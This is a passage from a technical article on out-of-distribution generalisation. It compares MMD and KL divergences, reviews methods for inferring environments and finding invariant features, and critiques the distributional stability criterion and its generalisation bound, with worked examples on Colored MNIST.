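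[1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(aᵢ, bⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out pairs with i = j. For the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77. Leaving out each point's similarity to itself makes the estimator unbiased, but the result can then be slightly negative when the distributions are close.

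A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Gaussian kernels are characteristic, but many simpler kernels aren't. With k(a, b) = ab, the MMD is the difference between the two means, so it would miss a change in noise variance. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are. The choice of kernel therefore determines which changes count, as does the choice between the two forms of strict invariance.

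Even a characteristic kernel needs a suitable width σ. If σ is very small, each point is similar only to itself, and if σ is very large, all points are about equally similar. The estimated MMD approaches zero in both cases. Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample, a rule of thumb that they describe as a compromise between these extremes.

### Why prediction rules are harder to compare

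Both divergences are simplest to apply to two distributions of one variable, with a sample from each. Comparing prediction rules means comparing a distribution of Y for every value of X, and if X is continuous, a sample rarely contains more than one outcome at any exact value. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) proved that if a test wrongly reports a difference between equal rules at most 5% of the time for all continuous distributions, it also detects any real difference at most 5% of the time. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a difference at random 5% of the time. This is because a single rule that varies extremely fast with X could have produced nearly the same data as two different rules.

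The result does not apply when X takes only a few values, because the data then contain many outcomes for each value. For example, *Colored MNIST* reduced to shape and colour has only four combinations of features. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that in the closely related problem of conditional independence, useful tests exist for discrete conditioning variables but not for continuous ones without further assumptions.

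Researchers usually assume that the rule varies smoothly, so outcomes at nearby inputs carry information about each other. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, review three forms of conditional MMD based on this idea. The first estimates the mean embedding of Y at each input by regression, then averages the squared distance between the two rules' embeddings over the inputs. The second compares the two rules as whole operators, without giving more weight to common inputs. The third gives both rules the same distribution of X and compares the resulting joint distributions. With a Gaussian kernel on X, the operator version is always the largest and the joint version the smallest, because averaging over inputs smooths out some of the differences. The assumption that connects the three requires the rule to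 be smooth relative to the kernel and the distribution of X, and Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to check in practice.

Nearest neighbours can also replace the regression. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) estimates the averaged version with them and proves that the resulting test detects any fixed difference once the sample is large enough. This is consistent with the result of Lee and colleagues, which concerns tests that limit false alarms at a given sample size for all continuous distributions at once. The nearest-neighbour guarantee is only asymptotic, and the sample size required may depend on the distribution.

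Lee and colleagues propose two other approaches. One is to pool the samples, label each point with its source, and test whether Y is independent of the label given X, which is equivalent to testing whether the rules are equal. The other is to reweight one sample to match the other's input distribution, then compare the joint distributions with an ordinary test. Reweighting works only if the estimated ratio of the input densities is accurate. Moskvichev and colleagues combine regression with an estimate of the probability that a given input came from each sample. Their estimator converges to the right value if the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough, so a very good model of either kind can make up for a poor one of the other.

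Applying the ordinary MMD to X and Y together, without such adjustments, can make a covariate shift look like a changed rule, because the joint distributions differ whenever the input distributions do, even if the rules are identical. It may also miss a change in the rule when X has many dimensions. *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the joint MMD becomes proportional to the MMD between the outcome distributions alone as the dimension of the conditioning variable grows. In Colored MNIST, comparing only the outcome distributions would show no difference between the training and test environments, because the two labels are equally common in both and only their relation to colour changes.

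Dividing the data into slices also leaves fewer points for each comparison. In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022), one training penalty applied the MMD separately to the data for each value of the outcome, while another reweighted the data and applied the MMD once. Both penalties had the same aim in theory, but the sliced estimates from training predicted the MMD on test data less reliably. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so this was due to estimation error rather than a distribution shift.

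Liu and colleagues compare prediction rules by fitting one model to the whole dataset and another to the weighted sub-population. For classification, they average the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to the actual outcomes. For regression, they assume that Y is Gaussian around a fitted mean with a constant variance. The score they use to find the worst sub-population omits the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' noise levels, so it is not an exact KL divergence in nats.

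The estimate depends on how flexible these models are. If all inputs are distinct, a classifier flexible enough to memorise the dataset gives every actual outcome a probability of 1. The rule then looks the same in every sub-population as it does overall, so the estimated DS is zero. Liu and colleagues typically fit linear models on top of the representation. These models usually cannot memorise the data, but they may miss nonlinear changes in the rule. A reported DS is therefore the instability that a particular type of model can detect, and it can differ from the population value in the definition.

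### How KL and MMD scale

For an outcome with a finite number of categories, the simplest kernel is 1 if two outcomes match and 0 if they don't. Gretton and colleagues show that the squared MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the category probabilities. If a yes-or-no outcome has probability p in the whole population and q in a sub-population, this sum is 2(q − p)². For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so the same change in probability produces a larger divergence when the outcome is rare. The table shows an increase of five percentage points from different starting points:

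| Probability in the whole | Probability in the sub-population | Squared MMD | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| 1% | 6% | 0.005 | 0.059 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.005 | 0.152 |

The better scale depends on the application. If the outcome is a rare side effect of a drug, a rise from 0.1% to 5.1% matters far more than one from 50% to 55%, and only the KL divergence reflects this. But estimates of small probabilities have large relative errors, and the KL divergence magnifies these errors too. Gretton and colleagues cite a proof that the chi-squared statistic is optimal for a related task, testing whether a sample fits a known distribution over categories. The statistic divides each squared difference by the category's expected probability, and for small changes the KL divergence is about half the corresponding chi-squared divergence.

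The minimum mass limits how much a very rare outcome can affect DS. With α₀ = 0.1, a sub-population can make an outcome at most ten times as common. Of the last two rows of the table, this allows the rise from 1% to 6% but not the rise from 0.1% to 5.1%, which would require an α₀ below 0.02. If the input is constant, DS is only 0.014 nats when the rarer outcome has a probability of 0.1%, and it is highest when that probability equals α₀, as in the first row of the loan example.

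The two measures also have different upper limits. The squared MMD cannot exceed twice the kernel's maximum, so its limit is 2 for the matching kernel and for any Gaussian kernel. In the loan example with α₀ = 0.1, the largest squared MMD is 1.62. If the default rate and α₀ were both 1%, it would rise only to 1.96, whereas DS would double from 2.30 to 4.61 nats.

For numerical outcomes, the MMD accounts for the distance between values, while the KL divergence depends only on how much the distributions overlap. Suppose a sensor's readings have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the average reading shifts by 0.1 in a new environment. The KL divergence is 50 nats because the two distributions barely overlap. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the squared MMD is only 0.01, so the shift appears negligible. With a width of 0.05, it is 1.6, close to the maximum. MMD values are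 therefore comparable only if they use the same kernel, and whoever chooses the kernel has to decide which differences in the outcome are large enough to matter.

The main statistical advantage of the MMD is that it requires no density estimate. Gretton and colleagues prove that, for a bounded kernel, its estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) when both samples have n points. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, and *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) likewise describes the amount of data required as essentially independent of dimension. By contrast, the error of a standard kernel density estimate shrinks like n^(−4/(4+d)) in d dimensions, so with ten dimensions, halving it takes about 11 times as much data. The usual MMD estimator compares every pair of points, so its computing time grows with the square of the sample size. Gretton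 and colleagues also give a less precise version whose computing time is proportional to n.

Much of this advantage disappears when the task is to compare prediction rules. Conditional versions of the MMD need a regression or a density ratio, so they too depend on how well a model fits. The KL approach needs only a model of Y given Φ(X), which a good classifier already provides, and not a density for the inputs. The n^(−1/2) bound also assumes independent samples from two fixed distributions. This assumption fails when an algorithm searches the training data for the most different sub-population or changes the representation during training. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) partly addresses the problem of a changing representation with an error bound for the MMD as a fairness penalty in training. If the penalty is small on a large enough sample,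 the true MMD between the two groups is small too. But the result requires the groups to be known in advance, so it does not cover a search over sub-populations.

### DIL-MMD and DIL-KL

In the abstract of their 2022 preprint, Liu and colleagues present DIL-MMD and DIL-KL, two implementations of the Distributionally Invariant Learning framework that use different divergences. They report guarantees for distributional invariance, bounds on the generalisation error gap and extensive experiments that support the algorithms. The abstract does not rank the two implementations or explain when to prefer one.

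Liu and colleagues give no reason for dropping the MMD from the 2024 paper, but KL is more practical for their purpose because a classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss already outputs the probabilities needed for the log-ratio. A conditional MMD would need a kernel for the outcomes and a separate method for estimating the embeddings.

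## Can stable features be found without environment labels?

A measure of stability helps with prediction only if it ranks invariant features above spurious ones. Earlier researchers faced another form of this problem when they tried to recover the missing environment labels from the pooled data and then applied a method such as IRM using those labels.

### Inferring the environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduces EIIL, a method that starts from a reference model, usually one trained with ERM. EIIL gives each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments and adjusts these probabilities to maximize the reference model's IRM penalty. An invariant learning method then trains a new model on the two inferred environments.

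Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on colour, the split that most violates invariance puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In pooled Colored MNIST, these groups make up 85% and 15% of the data. Colour is always right in the first and always wrong in the second, so IRM has to drop it. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, because errors in shape and colour are independent. Colour's reliability differs much more between these groups than between the original environments, and IRM reached higher test accuracy with the inferred split than with the original one.

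If the reference model relied on shape, the same procedure would separate the images whose shape agrees with the label from the rest. Shape would then look completely unstable, while colour would agree with the label 85% of the time in both environments and appear invariant. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the reference model. Their proof requires a reference model that uses only the spurious feature, and an ERM model happens to come close to this on Colored MNIST. If the reference model uses a mixture of features, the method may still work, but without a guarantee.

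They also describe a simpler version, which groups examples with similar predictions and then splits each group by label between two environments. With colour as the reference, the groups are the red and the green images. Several splits violate the invariance constraint as much as possible, and one of them sends label 1 to the same environment in both groups. In that split, every image in an environment has the same label, so shape is no longer invariant either.

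*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (HRM; Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed reference model with a loop. HRM first clusters the data by how the outcome depends on the features currently classed as variant, which at the start means all features. Each cluster has its own regression model, and a point belongs mostly to the cluster whose model fits it best. HRM then uses the clusters as environments and learns which features have a stable relation to the outcome across them. It uses the remaining features for the next clustering.

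They argue that even labelled environments may need dividing further. In their example, 90% of the cats in each of two environments are photographed in water and 90% of the dogs on grass. The signature of a photographer called Irma appears on 90% of the cat pictures in one environment and 10% in the other. Comparing the two environments shows that the signature is spurious, but it can't show that the background is too, because the background's relation to the animal is the same in both. Separating the 90% of pictures with the typical background from the other 10% within each environment would reveal this.

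HRM assumes that each input variable is either invariant or variant, which is not true of pixels. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) therefore runs the loop on features derived from a neural network. Its method, KerHRM, represents each input by the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters at the start of training. Training a very wide network is approximately linear regression on these gradients. In each round, KerHRM finds the direction that the invariant predictor uses, removes it from the data and clusters what is left. An extra loss term steers the network towards the invariant direction.

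In their 2022 preprint on distributional invariance, Liu and colleagues object that inferring the environments may already violate the invariance that the next step is meant to find. In the split based on shape, for example, the relation between shape and label is completely different in the two inferred environments, although it was the same in both real ones. In their 2024 paper, they extend this criticism to HRM and KerHRM, which share that paper's first author.

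### Two processes, one dataset

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no method can solve the problem from inputs and outcomes alone. Their example uses the pooled distribution of Colored MNIST, reduced to shape, colour and label:

| | Colour agrees with the label | Colour contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape contradicts the label | 21.25% | 3.75% |

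Colored MNIST, in which the label is a noisy copy of shape and colour is a noisy copy of the label, produces these shares, but so does a process with the roles of shape and colour reversed. In the reversed process, colour is a fair coin flip, the label copies colour 85% of the time in both environments, and shape copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, so colour is invariant and shape is spurious. With equal amounts of data from both environments, the two processes have identical pooled distributions, and an algorithm that sees only pooled data cannot distinguish them. Whether it relies on shape, colour or both, it uses a spurious feature in at least one of the two processes.

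The example is one case of a general result. Lin and colleagues prove that when spurious features are related to the outcome, a different choice of invariant and spurious features, with suitable noise, can generate the same pooled distribution.

They also tested this on images by building a version of Colored MNIST in which the label follows colour. In each test environment, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

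| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is invariant | Test accuracy when colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL discarded colour on both datasets. It assumes that ERM relies on the spurious feature, which is true on Colored MNIST but not on the other dataset, so it works only on Colored MNIST. IRM did well on both because it had the environment labels.

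For a given α₀ and kind of selection, distributional stability also depends only on the pooled distribution. The stability of shape is therefore the same under both processes, and so is the stability of colour. Whichever feature ranks as more stable, the ranking is wrong for one of the processes.

### What extra information can settle the question?

Lin and colleagues propose using an additional variable Z, such as when or where each data point was collected. Their method, ZIN, learns a function that assigns points to environments based on Z alone. Its penalty is the extra loss a shared classifier has in each environment compared with the best classifier for that environment. Training is adversarial, choosing the split to make this penalty large and the features to make the sum of average loss and penalty small.

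Under some technical assumptions, ZIN finds exactly the invariant features if Z meets two conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, no split based on Z provides further information about Y.
- For every spurious feature, some split based on Z changes the relation between that feature and Y.

Without the first condition, ZIN may reject invariant features, and without the second it may keep spurious ones. Lin and colleagues show that a split violates the first condition if it is based on Y, if it is based on X and Y together, or if each data point is assigned freely. In all these cases the split can reveal random noise in the outcome. EIIL assigns each data point freely, so this result applies to it.

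In a simulation, an invariant feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while a spurious one agreed 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. Given the time of each point, ZIN was 85.4% accurate in the worst test environment, almost the same as IRM with the true environments. ERM reached 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. On real data, the choice of Z mattered. In classifying land cover from satellite measurements, first outside Africa and then in Africa, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as Z but only 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

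Verifying that condition takes causal knowledge, because it refers to the unknown invariant features. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, replace it with one that can be tested on data. Their method, TIVA, searches the inputs for variables that are independent of Y and uses them to split the data. The justification assumes faithfulness, meaning that every causal connection shows up as a statistical dependence. A variable independent of Y then cannot be an effect of Y, so it provides no information about Y once Y's direct causes are known.

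TIVA does not contradict the impossibility result, because it assumes more about the data. Suitable variables must exist among the inputs, and splitting on them must reveal the instability of every spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, neither shape nor colour is independent of the label, so neither is suitable. Whether shape and colour match is independent of the label, but splitting on it would make shape look unstable, because shape agrees with the label in 94% of the images where the two match and in only 35% of those where they don't. This combination of shape and colour violates faithfulness. The argument of Tan and colleagues therefore works for separate variables in a causal graph, but not for every function of the inputs that is independent of the label.

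### Stability values for Colored MNIST

We can work out the definition of distributional stability (DS) exactly for the two-feature version of pooled Colored MNIST. Suppose first that sub-populations may be selected on both X and Y, as Liu and colleagues allow.

If the representation is shape, the worst sub-population is the images whose shape contradicts the label. They make up 25% of the data, so they qualify for any α₀ up to 0.25. Every image in this group has a label whose pooled probability given the shape is 0.25, so the divergence is log(1/0.25) = 1.39 nats. No sub-population can have a larger divergence, because no label has a lower pooled probability given the shape.

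For colour, the contradicting images make up 15% of the data. This is above the minimum size α₀ = 0.1, so they count as a sub-population, and DS is log(1/0.15) = 1.90 nats. Shape has a lower DS, so it counts as more stable.

With α₀ = 0.2, the contradicting images are too few to form a sub-population. They can have a total weight of at most 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and images whose colour agrees with the label have to supply the other 0.25. The divergence is largest when these all have the same colour, say green:

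- Red images have a weight of 0.375, and their colour always contradicts the label. They contribute 0.375 × log(1/0.15) = 0.71.
- Green images have a weight of 0.625, and their colour contradicts the label in 60% of cases. They contribute 0.625 × [0.6 log(0.6/0.15) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.85)] = 0.33.

The total is 1.04 nats. Spreading the agreeing images evenly over both colours would give 0.90. Shape's value is still 1.39, so colour now counts as more stable. The ranking changes at an α₀ of about 0.17.

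The same method gives the other values in this table, in nats:

| Representation | Selection on X and Y, α₀ = 0.1 | Selection on X and Y, α₀ = 0.2 | Selection on X only, α₀ = 0.1 or 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.36 |
| Colour | 1.90 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Shape and colour | 1.75 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Shape has a better DS than colour at α₀ = 0.1 only because it is noisier. When the images in which a feature contradicts the label are numerous enough to form a sub-population, DS is the logarithm of one over their share, so a feature that is wrong more often gets a lower, and so better, DS. In the variant by Kamath and colleagues, shape is still the invariant feature, but it agrees with the label in 90% of the pooled data, while colour agrees in 77.5%. With α₀ = 0.1, shape's DS is therefore 2.30, which is worse than colour's 1.49.

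As with the default rate in the loan example, DS peaks when the error rate equals α₀, so the ranking changes with α₀ and does not always favour the noisier feature. At α₀ = 0.1, both error rates are above the peak and the feature with the higher rate has the advantage, while at α₀ = 0.2 colour's error rate is below the peak. Neither ranking depends on how the original environments differed.

The problem is worse for numerical outcomes with continuous noise, because the exact measure cannot rank representations at all. When α₀ = 0.1, the tenth of the data with the highest outcomes at each feature value always forms a sub-population. It has the same distribution of features as the whole population, but its outcome density at each feature value is ten times as high wherever it is nonzero. The divergence therefore equals its maximum, log 10, for every representation.

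Selecting on X alone removes the noise, but a criterion based on the resulting values would keep colour, the spurious feature. Shape and colour together have a DS of zero by construction, even though their rule reverses in the test environment. Shape alone looks unstable because, in the 32.5% of images where shape and colour point to different labels, it is right only 35% of the time, compared with 75% overall, which gives a divergence of 0.36 nats. Colour is right in the other 65% of those images, compared with 85% overall, which gives a divergence of 0.12 nats.

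So the set of sub-populations has to be narrowed using knowledge beyond the pooled distribution. If sub-populations may differ only in their proportions of the two original environments, shape has a DS of zero and colour has a DS of 0.011 nats. This ranking is correct for the right reason, but it requires the environment labels. A variable Z that meets Lin and colleagues' conditions could replace the labels. A minimum mass alone does not replace them, because it limits the size of a sub-population but not what its members have in common.

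### Can training or a narrower set of groups help?

Liu and colleagues minimise the average loss plus λ times DS, which discourages useless representations such as the one with neither feature. But in the example, no value of λ makes shape alone the best of the four representations when α₀ is 0.1 or 0.2. The lowest possible cross-entropy loss is 0.35 nats with both features, 0.42 with colour alone, 0.56 with shape alone and 0.69 with neither. With α₀ = 0.1, using both features gives the lowest combined objective when λ is below about 0.32, and using neither gives the lowest when λ is above that. With α₀ = 0.2, the switch comes at about 0.91.

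The actual algorithm may behave differently because it approximates the penalty and its restricted models cannot reproduce every pattern of noise. The Gaussian models for regression, for instance, do not exactly match the upper tenth of the outcomes, which can break the tie between representations. But the restriction helps little when a simple model can describe the selected noise. In the group of images whose shape contradicts the label, a model only has to predict the opposite of what the shape indicates.

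Noise also matters less when the invariant features almost determine the outcome. If shape agreed with the label 99% of the time, its DS at α₀ = 0.1 would be 0.27, far below colour's 1.90. The criterion would then favour shape, but because of its accuracy rather than its stability. A spurious feature that agreed with the label 99% of the time in the pooled data would get the same value.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Heterogeneity*, build the restriction on models into the measure. Predictive heterogeneity is the largest amount of additional information about Y that models of a chosen type can extract from X when the data are divided into sub-populations. A split that these models cannot exploit adds nothing to the measure. For data that follow a single rule with Gaussian noise of variance σ², they prove that the measure is at most πσ², so a little noise can produce only a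 little apparent heterogeneity. DS, by contrast, reaches its maximum for any amount of continuous noise. They also prove that predictive heterogeneity is zero in a simple linear case, but that proof considers only splits within which the noise is independent of the input.

If any split is allowed, predictive heterogeneity has the same difficulty with Colored MNIST. Splitting the images by whether shape agrees with the label lets shape predict the label perfectly in both parts, which adds 0.56 nats of information. Splitting them by whether colour agrees does the same for colour and adds 0.42 nats. Both gains are the largest possible, and each equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once the feature is known. Shape therefore appears more heterogeneous than colour, again because it is noisier.

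Another approach is to specify the relevant groups in advance. A predictor is calibrated if the average outcome equals the prediction among all cases that receive the same prediction. Multicalibration, an idea from fairness research, requires this within every group in a specified class. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) allow groups to depend on both X and Y and to contain cases with different weights. They prove that if the groups correspond to the environments that make up the data, multicalibration is equivalent to the mean-based version of strict invariance. The equivalence also holds approximately, but its error bound loosens as the smallest environment's share of the data shrinks.

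Wu and colleagues also show why the class cannot contain every group. If it includes a group in which each case is weighted by its outcome, a multicalibrated predictor would have to predict every outcome exactly, which is impossible when labels are noisy. The images whose shape contradicts the label cause a similar failure. A predictor that gives the label indicated by the shape a probability of 75% is calibrated in both original environments but not in this group, where that label never occurs. They also describe the largest class for which a given predictor can be multicalibrated. It consists of weighted combinations of the distributions in which no adjustment to the predictor's outputs would reduce its squared error. Whenever there is noise, selecting freely on X and Y produces groups outside this class.

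When data have no environment labels, Wu and colleagues define the group by an initial model's errors, giving more weight to cases with larger errors. In predicting a ship's power consumption under new conditions, their algorithm had an average error of 1.61, compared with 1.92 for ERM and 1.69 for a method that minimises the worst sub-population's loss. The standard errors were about 0.2, so only the comparison with ERM suggests a real difference. The group depends on the initial model, as the split does in EIIL. If that model relies on colour in pooled Colored MNIST, the method will reject colour under both of Lin and colleagues' processes, although colour is invariant in one of them.

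### Limits that remain with labels

Environment labels remove the ambiguity in Lin and colleagues' example, but they do not always identify a single set of features. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes every invariant set of variables, assuming that no environment changes the mechanism that produces Y. Under two conditions on the environments, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all of Y's direct causes and none of its effects. It may also contain any number of irrelevant variables, so only the smallest invariant set is unique. These extra variables are mostly harmless for prediction, because they do not change the prediction rule once the direct causes are known.

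The two conditions matter more. The first is that the environments show that every set containing an effect of Y is not invariant, and the second is that they show the same for every set that omits a direct cause. Colored MNIST meets the first condition because colour's relation to the label varies. It fails the second, so invariant causal prediction accepts the empty set there. Patel also found that testing for invariance is difficult in practice. Two natural tests that should have rejected truly invariant sets 5% of the time rejected them 49% and 100% of the time.

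Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study how much environments must differ for the invariant features to be identified. They measure this diversity by γ, which reflects how far the expected values of the spurious features, given the invariant ones, vary between environments. Their linear model assumes Gaussian data and environments that change only how spurious features depend on Y. If that dependence is the same everywhere, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. When the environments differ enough in every spurious direction, the required sample size is proportional to 1/γ². In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. In another comparison, ten times as much data increased it from 70% to 100%.

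Even with sufficient diversity, finding the invariant features may take too much computation to be practical. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds these features from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve a problem they assume is computationally hard.

The results on Colored MNIST are less clear-cut. Increasing the difference in colour's error rate between the training environments from 0 to 0.8 raised IRM's accuracy in the worst group from 61% to 84%. But it also raised ERM's from 54% to 76%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the invariance penalty. The original version of the task has a difference of only 0.1. An inferred split can have a difference of 1, as when EIIL separates the images by whether colour agrees with the label, but the algorithm creates this difference by sorting the data, so it is not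 evidence that real environments differ so much.

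## What does the generalisation guarantee promise?

A model can have a generalisation guarantee even if nobody has identified the invariant features, as long as something limits how far the prediction rule can change. Liu and colleagues prove such a guarantee for latent heterogeneity, where the training data come from unlabelled sources and the model has to predict in a target environment that may not be among them. The guarantee limits how much a change in the rule can raise the model's loss in the target environment. It assumes a link between this change and the variation within the training data.

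### The learnability assumption

The link is an expansion function, a concept that Ye, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). It takes the amount of variation in training and returns the largest change allowed at test time. A function s qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- s(x) never falls as x grows.
- s(x) is at least x.
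- s(0) = 0, and s(x) approaches 0 as x does.

Ye and colleagues consider the last condition the crucial one. Under this condition, a relation that barely varies in training can change only slightly at test time.

Liu and colleagues apply the function to distributional stability (DS). They call the problem learnable if there is an expansion function s for which

KL( test rule ‖ training rule ) ≤ s( DS(α₀) ).

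Both rules are for Y given Φ(X). The divergence averages over the target's inputs, as the definition of DS averages over a sub-population's inputs.

If the target environment is a sub-population of mass at least α₀, the assumption holds with s(x) = x, because DS is the largest divergence of any such sub-population. In Colored MNIST with α₀ = 0.1, colour has a DS of 1.90 nats, and its rule in the test environment diverges from the pooled rule by 1.40 nats. With α₀ = 0.2, the test environment is no longer one of these sub-populations and DS is only 1.04 nats, so s has to allow a change at least 34% larger than any found in training.

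Checking the assumption for a target outside the set requires outcomes from that target. For example, the pooled Colored MNIST data would be the same whether colour matched the label in 10% of test images or in 85%.

The assumption is also weak if s can be any expansion function. For any single representation with a positive DS and a finite divergence at test time, some multiple of x satisfies the inequality. The assumption restricts the target only if the analyst fixes s in advance or requires the same s to work for many representations.

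Ye and colleagues give an example of a problem that is not learnable. In training, every image with label 0 has a red background and every image with label 1 has a blue one, and at test time the colours are reversed. Colour does not vary in training for a given label, so s(0) = 0 would allow no change at test time. If 1% of the training images broke the pattern and α₀ were 0.1, colour's DS would be 0.27 nats and its divergence at test time 4.61, so s(x) = 17x would satisfy the inequality. The problem would then count as learnable for this feature, although the guarantee would be very weak.

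### The theorem and its proof

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the difference between a model's expected loss at each input under the test rule and under the training rule, averaged over the inputs. If the loss lies between 0 and M, this average difference is at most of order √(1 − exp(−s(DS))).

The proof starts from a single value of the features. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If a loss lies between 0 and M, its expected value can differ between the two distributions by at most M times this distance. For example, when the chance that colour contradicts the label rises from 15% to 90%, the distance is 0.75, and the colour predictor's error rate rises by the same amount.

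The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then replaces total variation with the KL divergence:

total variation ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)).

The next step is to average over the inputs. The right-hand side is a concave function of KL, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at most its value at the average KL. The learnability assumption limits that average to s(DS), which gives

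gap ≤ M · √(1 − exp(−s(DS))).

The proof in Liu and colleagues' appendix differs slightly. It gives both rules the same feature distribution, so the averaging step is unnecessary. This must be the distribution that the learnability assumption averages over, which here is the target's. The proof also uses a factor of 2M, twice what a nonnegative loss requires.

A more important difference is that the appendix uses Pinsker's inequality, total variation ≤ √(KL/2), and then replaces the result with an expression of order √(1 − exp(−s(DS))). Without an extra constant, this replacement fails when the divergence exceeds about 1.6 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality becomes tighter than Pinsker's at the same point, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). A constant factor of 1.26 is enough for divergences up to 3 nats, but no constant works for all divergences.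 Using Bretagnolle–Huber from the start repairs the proof, so the theorem is correct.

Both inequalities give valid bounds, and an analyst can use whichever is smaller. For a loss between 0 and 1 and s(x) = x, they give:

| DS, in nats | Bound from Bretagnolle–Huber | Bound from Pinsker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 1.39 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2.30 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that Pinsker's bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats, because total variation cannot exceed 1. For small values, both bounds grow with the square root of DS, so halving either one requires a DS about a quarter as large. Even at a DS of 0.01, Pinsker's bound allows an error rate of 5% to rise to 12%, and the other bound allows it to rise to 15%.

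### When outcomes are noisy

Noise can make DS so high that the bound becomes useless. For example, suppose the loss is the error rate, and a feature contradicts a yes-or-no outcome in a share e of cases at each feature value. If e is at least α₀, the contradicting cases form a sub-population, so DS is at least log(1/e). Even with s(x) = x, the bound on the gap is then at least √(1 − e). Adding e, the error rate under the training rule, gives at least 1, so the theorem does not rule out an error rate of 100%.

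The next table uses α₀ = 0.1, s(x) = x and a feature with two equally common values. Its last column shows the highest error rate that occurs in any sub-population, which is the smaller of e/α₀ and 100%.

| Error rate in training | DS, in nats | Theorem's limit on test error | Highest error in any sub-population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 20% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.27 | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 2.30 | none | 100% |
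| 25% | 1.39 | none | 100% |

For targets within the sub-population set, the theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee than directly calculating the worst loss, which distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) guards against. The theorem can add information only for targets outside the set, but there s may have to exceed x, which would weaken the bound further.

For numerical outcomes with continuous noise, DS equals its maximum, log(1/α₀), for every representation. The bound with s(x) = x is then √(1 − α₀), which is above 0.7 for every permitted α₀.

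A narrower set of sub-populations would give smaller bounds. If sub-populations may differ only in their proportions of the two training environments of Colored MNIST, shape has a DS of zero, and the theorem correctly guarantees that its rule will not change. Colour has a DS of 0.011 nats. An analyst who allowed a tenfold expansion, s(x) = 10x, would get a bound of 0.32 for colour, but the colour predictor's error rate rises by 0.75. To cover the real test environment, s must expand 0.011 to 1.40, a factor of almost 130. The narrow set therefore gives an informative bound, but whether it holds depends on the choice of s, whereas s(x) = x with the full set covers many targets but gives a nearly uninformative bound.

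Simple models can give estimates of DS that are much lower than the exact value, but using a lower estimate in the formula does not strengthen the guarantee. If an estimate replaces the exact DS, s(x) = x may fail even for targets that are sub-populations.

### What the bound leaves out

The theorem compares two rules at the same inputs, so it does not account for covariate shift. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of sharp photographs and 40% of blurred ones. If the share of blurred photographs rises from 10% in training to 90% at test time, the error rate rises from 8.5% to 36.5%. The rule has not changed, so the gap in the theorem is zero. A bound on the total rise in loss would need a second term for the change in the inputs.

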